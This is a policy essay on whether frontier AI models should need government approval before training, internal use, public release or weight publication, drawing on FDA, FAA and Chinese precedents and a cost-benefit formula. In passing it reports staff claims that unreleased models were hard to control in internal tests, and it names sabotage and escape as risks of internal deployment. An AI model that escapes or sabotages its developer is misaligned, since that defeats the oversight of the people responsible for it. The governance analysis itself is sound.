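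A sensible compromise would be a small regulator with the legal powers in the table above, which could order AISI to test a model and publish its findings. AISI would keep its informal research conversations private unless it learned of an imminent danger. The regulator would need perhaps 20 or 30 experts of its own to understand AISI's results and notice when they were weak. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and a compulsory review of every major launch could easily do that, so the government would have to fund the reviews as well as AISI's existing research. If it couldn't hire enough people for both bodies, I would put them all in one and accept that companies might be less frank, because a regulator that couldn't judge safety cases would be worse.

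### Capacity first, or the legal duty first?

Opponents of approval say a government should build expertise before it makes anyone wait for permission. Narayan made a similar point using the history of factory inspection. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

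But Parliament created those inspectors through the Factory Act of 1833, which also set the limits on working hours that they enforced. The Act created the duty and the capacity to enforce it together, though the capacity was far too small at first. More recently, drug companies in the United States had needed FDA approval for new drugs for decades, and by the 1980s they were complaining of long delays. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge them fees, and within about five years it had hired some 600 more reviewers and was deciding much faster. Companies accepted the fees because they could not sell a drug without a decision. But Congress also tied the fees to deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

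Britain assembled more than a hundred experts at AISI without a legal duty, so a duty isn't strictly necessary. But goodwill and bipartisan praise don't necessarily produce a budget, as CAISI's experience shows. A duty helps mainly because it brings in fees, guarantees that reviewers will have real models to work on, and makes staff shortages a problem for companies, which can lobby to fix them. If the duty begins before anyone can carry it out, however, the first developers to apply will face an arbitrary decision or a very long wait.

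A law can deal with this by taking effect in stages. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but didn't let the Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, which gave the AI Office two years to hire. A law on safety cases could begin with the levy, the right of access and a duty to file. For the first year or two, reviewers would judge each case as if they could refuse approval, but the developer could still release the model unless officials used a separate power to stop it.

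This trial period could also measure how good the reviewers are. The regulator could give the same case to two teams and see how often they agree, as the conference organisers did. It could also ask a developer to plant a serious flaw in a copy of an old safety case, or to supply a model with a hidden dangerous ability, and count how many teams find it. If three in ten do, that gives a first estimate of *a*, the share of dangerous models that approval would catch, which is now a guess. Parliament or Congress could then decide which kinds of model should wait for permission. The original law should set the date of that decision, because otherwise a developer that wanted to avoid approval could lobby to keep the regulator too small to pass the test.

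## What would need approval, how quickly, and at what cost

A legislature that decides which models need approval must also decide whether developers need it to start a large training run, use a model inside the company, offer it to the public, or publish its weights. Developers would also need to know how long a decision could take and what happens if the regulator never answers. A rule that has wide exemptions and grants approval by default when the regulator doesn't answer could prevent less harm than a well-drafted power to order developers to stop.

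### What made approval work for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may take the next step. Companies usually test more under this system than they would by choice, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also have a reason to behave well between applications, since much of their future profit depends on products the regulator hasn't seen yet. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that rich technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense, which they can't do with a refusal.

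The table lists the main conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think made this work for drugs, with an assessment of frontier AI in late 2026.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule that stays the same | A model whose weights, tools and instructions keep changing |
| Known companies | Each application has a named sponsor | A few leading developers, but many people who modify open models |
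| Measurable risks | Doctors know to look for liver damage, and trials can count the cases | No record of catastrophes to count |
| Visible testing | Hospitals and outside scientists take part in trials | Mostly private |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a new drug in secret | Large training runs leave traces, but internal use is easy to hide |

A 2024 paper concluded that the conditions for effective approval of frontier models might not exist yet. One concern it raises is that testers mostly look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

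But Carpenter and Ezell don't treat the obstacles as permanent. Under a 1906 law, the US government could act against bad medicines only after they went on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, and testing methods improved alongside the law. An AI regulator could also begin with lighter rules and learn from them. They acknowledge, though, that society may not be able to recover from the worst AI accidents and try again.

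In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) is more hopeful and sets out a full approval process modelled on the FAA's. Salvador argues that a regulator can place checks between the stages of development, which are roughly the same for all developers, and that few models are dangerous enough to need checking. Salvador also cites American aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010, but that count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes abroad.

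### Four points at which a developer could have to wait

| Approval before | What a reviewer can examine | What a refusal can prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Forecasts, security, and plans for containment and shutdown | Accidents in training, theft of the finished model | The model doesn't exist yet |
| Internal deployment | The model, its permissions and the company's monitoring | Sabotage, escapes, AI research that nobody oversees | The company can hide it |
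| Public release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers | The company may have used the model for months already |
| Publishing the weights | The model with its safeguards removed | Misuse that nobody can later switch off | A foreign developer may publish a similar model |

The argument for approval before training is that an unreleased model is already dangerous. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and hurts nobody, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can use it straight away.

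Under Salvador's plan, a developer would need authorization for any training run above 10^26 operations. The application would cover five things:

1. the model's design and training data;
2. a timetable for the computing;
3. forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several points in training, with a margin of error;
4. safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
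5. data centres secure enough to keep out the people likely to want the model.

The forecasts give developers a useful incentive to predict accurately. A company that predicts too much ability pays for safeguards it doesn't need, while one that predicts too little may have to pause when the model exceeds the forecast. But some abilities appear suddenly, and for a new kind of model an honest margin of error might be so wide that the forecast rules out very little. In practice, the regulator would mostly be approving the laboratory, which is still worthwhile because the ability to contain a model and shut it down is among the few things a developer can already prove.

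*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a slower route to government approval. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case for each one, and eventually wait for approval. Belfield thinks this would add little work, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully. This is plausible for one or two huge runs a year, but less so for the many smaller reinforcement learning runs that now follow them.

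The Ban Superintelligence Act would go further. Wilkins reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits, that its secretary could define "advanced" AI and move the threshold, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. A movable threshold would keep up with the technology, but it would let one official close a whole field of research.

Approval has its clearest advantage over a power to order a stop when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because an order made after publication can't bring them back. A reviewer has to assume that somebody will remove the published model's refusals, so evidence about safeguards counts for little. The developer would have to show that the model can't do serious harm, or that it adds little to what people can already download. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve a model for use through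 the company's servers but refuse to let the company publish the weights.

### The models that stay inside the company

Most proposals focus on public release, which may no longer be enough. More than two dozen people told Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others think the companies should stop training new ones.

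These sources are anonymous, but Anthropic has since published some of the evidence itself. Its charts of 4 December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells.

Suppose a law required approval only for public release, and the regulator refused Anthropic's November model. The company could keep using it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. It might use the model more, because the computers set aside for customers would be free for research. The public would lose the model's benefits but would still face the danger of sabotage or escape.

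The company could also sell things the model had made. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, where the strongest models would stay inside the companies and outsiders would get products for business, science and mathematics. A law would have to specify whether a customer who buys a program or a drug design but never talks to the model is using a released model.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A rule for internal deployment would rest on the same reasoning, although the spokesperson was describing Anthropic's own duties, not calling for permits.

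An approval rule could apply when the developer first lets the model act on real company systems, or lets it do research that people don't fully check. It can't require permission every time an engineer tries out a model. The regulator could approve some jobs and not others. A company might get permission to use a model for mathematics on a sealed machine, but need a stronger safety case before the model could edit its own training code.

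Enforcement is harder here than at release, and Salvador's list of five big challenges begins with unapproved use, for example inside the company. Belfield describes a way to find hidden training runs, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with unreported work, but the auditor doesn't learn what the work is. This method would be much less useful for finding forbidden uses of a model, because a developer's chips are always busy. A regulator would have to rely on logs, resident inspectors and employees who felt safe reporting a breach.

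Some of the necessary records may soon exist. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk teams. A law could require every large developer to do the same.

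### Computing, capability or the whole company

Whichever point a legislature chooses, it has to define who is covered. Most laws and proposals use the amount of computing used in training, because a developer knows it in advance and an outsider can roughly check it. When Salvador proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024, no existing model had reached it, but the largest future ones were expected to.

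That expectation was tested in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Any exceptions may well include Mythos and Fable, according to a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. The threshold could therefore still be catching the strongest models while missing others close behind them. That would be a serious gap in an approval rule, because a model slightly behind the best one may be just as able to help an attacker.

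IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has suggested a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Cutting the threshold tenfold would therefore keep models of that ability covered for roughly two years, but it would also cover many ordinary models that nobody is worried about.

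Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that people can't easily agree on what computing to count. If one model writes the training data for another, a regulator has to decide whether the computing used to write it counts toward the new model's total. The regulator also has to decide how to count a training run that failed halfway and restarted. A limit on training computing also doesn't account for how much better a model can do when it gets more time to think about each question.

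One proposal would cover companies rather than individual models, for example any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. It puts only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Covering companies suits rules on security, record-keeping and internal deployment, which concern the whole company. It is a poor trigger for approval on its own, because Google would need permission for every small translation model, while a small firm with an efficient method or stolen weights would need none.

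A rule based on measured capability would track the actual danger most closely. But nobody can measure a model before it exists, and the developer has an incentive to run weak tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can define dangerous properties well while experts still disagree about what those properties are.

A workable law could use each measure for what it does best. A company's spending would determine whether it must report and admit inspectors. Short tests at fixed points in training would identify the models that need approval, and the regulator could repeat those tests. A computing threshold would remain as a backup to catch any previously unknown company that rents a very large data centre.

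### Deadlines, silence and conditional approval

Under a 1938 American law, the FDA had a 60-day deadline to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She kept finding the evidence inadequate and asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency had approved it.

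If a model is approved automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, safety depends on officials who are as stubborn as Kelsey. But an understaffed regulator could ban a model by ignoring it if the developer had to wait for an answer. A law could give the regulator 60 days, with one extension if it gives written reasons, and then let the developer ask a judge to order a decision. The developer would still have to wait for that decision, but the regulator couldn't delay for ever. Small updates could safely be approved automatically if the regulator doesn't respond in time. The FDA's usual six to ten months would be far too slow for most AI models, which developers often replace sooner than that. But very short deadlines have drawbacks too, as the FDA's later record shows.

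A regulator that is unsure about a model can approve it with conditions, such as a limited group of customers or further tests after launch. Companies don't always meet these conditions. One study cited by Carpenter and Ezell looked at drugs the FDA approved in 2008 and found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI approval should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the developer has delivered the promised evidence. The company would then have a reason to finish the tests, and if it didn't, the approval would end without officials having to withdraw a popular product.

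### Changing, withdrawing and appealing

A developer may change a model's instructions every week, so the law has to define what counts as a new model. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting the maker describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need new approval. For frontier models, a repair to a filter should go out at once, because delaying a security fix does harm. New weights could need a short comparison with the approved version. New tools or more freedom to act without a person should usually reopen the safety case, as Boeing's change to MCAS should have done. The regulator would also have to limit the total amount of change, or a developer could turn an approved model into a very different one through many small changes.

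Under a recall power alone, people can use a model until officials act, so Salvador goes too far in arguing that any regulator able to recall a model already controls its release, and so is an approval regulator "in all but name". An approval regulator also needs a recall power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Withdrawing a model can itself be dangerous once hospitals or banks depend on it, so a developer should have to keep an older approved version ready to replace it.

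Appeals need to be quick, and the company should normally wait for the outcome before launching the model. A judge can check whether the regulator followed its own rules and treated companies alike, but a small technical panel would be better at deciding whether a test was sound. The law should probably let outsiders appeal against approvals too. If only developers can appeal, a regulator that wants to avoid appeals will tend to approve models.

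The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that the White House's informal vetting had created something like an "FDA for AI" without the FDA's standards. Cato opposes vetting, but a formal law could do better on this point. The regulator could publish every decision with its reasons, conditions and safety case, leaving out trade secrets and instructions for attacks. It should also publish refusals, because other developers learn more from them than from approvals. Salvador notes that the FAA has protected aircraft makers' designs well, though a stolen model would be much easier to copy than an airliner.

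### China's registration system

China has required checks before release since August 2023, though mainly to guard against a different danger. Before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration is formally a filing, but officials test the service and can withhold registration, so in practice it works much like approval.

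The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. It registered about 30 a month in 2025, far more than the 20 or so major models a year that a frontier regulator might face. Another 306 applications, built on already registered models, had gone through a simpler local procedure.

Officials can handle so many because the test is standardized. Under the national standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Other countries could usefully copy the limit on needless refusals.

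China's system tolerates 100 bad answers in 1,000 because it is designed to control everyday content. It would be useless for deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, where even one useful answer may be too many. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they leave the same gap for internal deployment as most Western proposals. China's experience shows that a government can run compulsory review on a large scale, but it provides little evidence that reviewers can judge a safety case.

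### When approval is worth its cost

Under the formula from the second section, approval is better than a power to stop when *p* × *H* × (*a* − *s*) > *d*. The left side is the expected harm that only approval would prevent, and the right side is the loss from the wait. The main parts of that loss are the delay to safe models, the extra delay when the regulator wrongly holds one back, and the cost of the review.

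Suppose that a new frontier model is worth $10 billion a year more to society than the best existing one, or about $200 million a week. Only the improvement counts, because people can keep using the older model. Suppose also that:

- review adds four weeks, at a cost of $800 million;
- the regulator wrongly holds back 5% of safe models for another 26 weeks, at an average cost of $260 million;
- the review itself costs about $3 million.

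Approval would cost a total of $1.06 billion per model. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, the harm is $1 trillion, and approval catches an extra 10% of dangerous models, it prevents $100 million of expected harm, less than a tenth of its cost. With the other assumptions unchanged, approval breaks even when the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 94.

| What changes | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Does approval pay? |
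|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $1.06 billion | No |
| The chance is 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $1.06 billion | Not quite |
| The chance is 1 in 100, and approval catches an extra 30% | $3 billion | $1.06 billion | Yes |
| Review adds one week and wrongly holds back 1% | $100 million | $255 million | No |
| The same quick review, but the harm is $10 trillion | $1 billion | $255 million | Yes |
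| The chance is 1 in 1,000,000, but everyone dies | $8 billion | $1.06 billion | Yes |

The last row values each of eight billion lives at $10 million. At that value, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs a month's delay, which is why people who take extinction seriously often find the rest of the debate irrelevant. But the row is also based on the assumption that approval would catch an extra tenth of the models capable of killing everyone, and nobody has any evidence for that figure.

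People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about approval because they disagree about how well regulators would do the job. If one person expects a competent office to answer within a week and another expects delays and costs like those of the Hinkley Point nuclear plant, they are in effect judging different policies.

Approval is more worthwhile when it is required only for the riskiest models. Suppose a screening test picks out one model in ten, and that model carries 80% of the group's risk. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is then 8 in 1,000, and approval prevents $800 million of expected harm. If the review adds two weeks, it costs $663 million, so it is worth doing for this model but would not be for all ten. This depends on the accuracy of the screening test, since reviewers would never see a dangerous model that the test missed.

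### Would approval protect the biggest companies?

Getting through a review takes staff and experience, and established companies would have more of both. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that a regulator's good opinion can shorten the wait, which favours companies it already knows. Worse, approval is easier to run when there are only a few firms, so the regulator has little reason to object if the industry stays concentrated.

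Salvador suggests subsidies for smaller developers. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application, and an AI regulator could do the same and handle cases in the order they arrive. If reporting requirements depend on a company's spending, they won't apply to most newcomers until they are large. But if legislators keep lowering the computing threshold to catch efficient models, the rules will reach companies that can't afford a compliance department. A single national system would at least spare those companies from dealing with fifty different state systems. Salvador thinks approval would be ineffective if each state ran its own system. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws, though it doesn't require approval.

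### What if other countries don't wait?

A foreign developer could release a dangerous model while a domestic one is still under review. If there is an even chance that somebody abroad will soon cause the same harm anyway, approval prevents only about half as much harm, so its supporters should halve the left side of the formula. This objection is fair, but it doesn't reduce the benefit to zero, particularly for the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

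Strict rules sometimes drive work abroad, but not always. European countries used to approve drugs on weaker evidence than the United States did. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. A large market can spread its rules because companies want to sell there. But a country can stop an unapproved drug at its border, while an attacker abroad can use an unapproved AI model against computers anywhere, so international agreement matters more for AI than it did for drugs.

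Belfield would pressure other countries by denying advanced chips to those without a certified system of regulation. The plan assumes that frontier models need enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced that need. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is starting to happen. As backslashN points out, a country or company could then do dangerous work on computers too small for anyone to monitor.

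How much an approval requirement reduces a developer's lead over rivals depends on when the review happens. If the developer can train its next model while officials review the current one for public release, it would lose some sales but little progress during a four-week review. Requiring approval before internal deployment would slow research directly, because the company's own researchers couldn't use the model until it was approved. That slowdown is the main attraction for people who fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than anyone can oversee, and the main objection for people who fear losing to China.

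### Open models

When developers publish a model's weights, universities can study it, hospitals can run it without sending records elsewhere, and customers have an alternative to a few large companies. An approval rule would threaten these benefits most, because developers can't enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public. Open developers could fairly complain that the regulator had banned their way of working rather than a particular danger.

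A regulator can meet part of this complaint by asking how much a new model adds. Most open models are well behind the frontier, so their developers could still argue simply that the models can't do serious harm. The developer of a stronger model could first offer it through its own servers for six months and let outside researchers test a version without safeguards. This would give people time to find a dangerous ability before anyone could download the model, though it wouldn't prove the model safe.

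Foreign open models are harder to control. A government can order domestic hosting companies not to distribute an unapproved model, and large businesses would probably obey, but a criminal can still download it from another country. Once criminals have the foreign model, refusing to approve a similar domestic one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of a useful model. A developer the regulator has already refused should then be able to ask for a new decision immediately.
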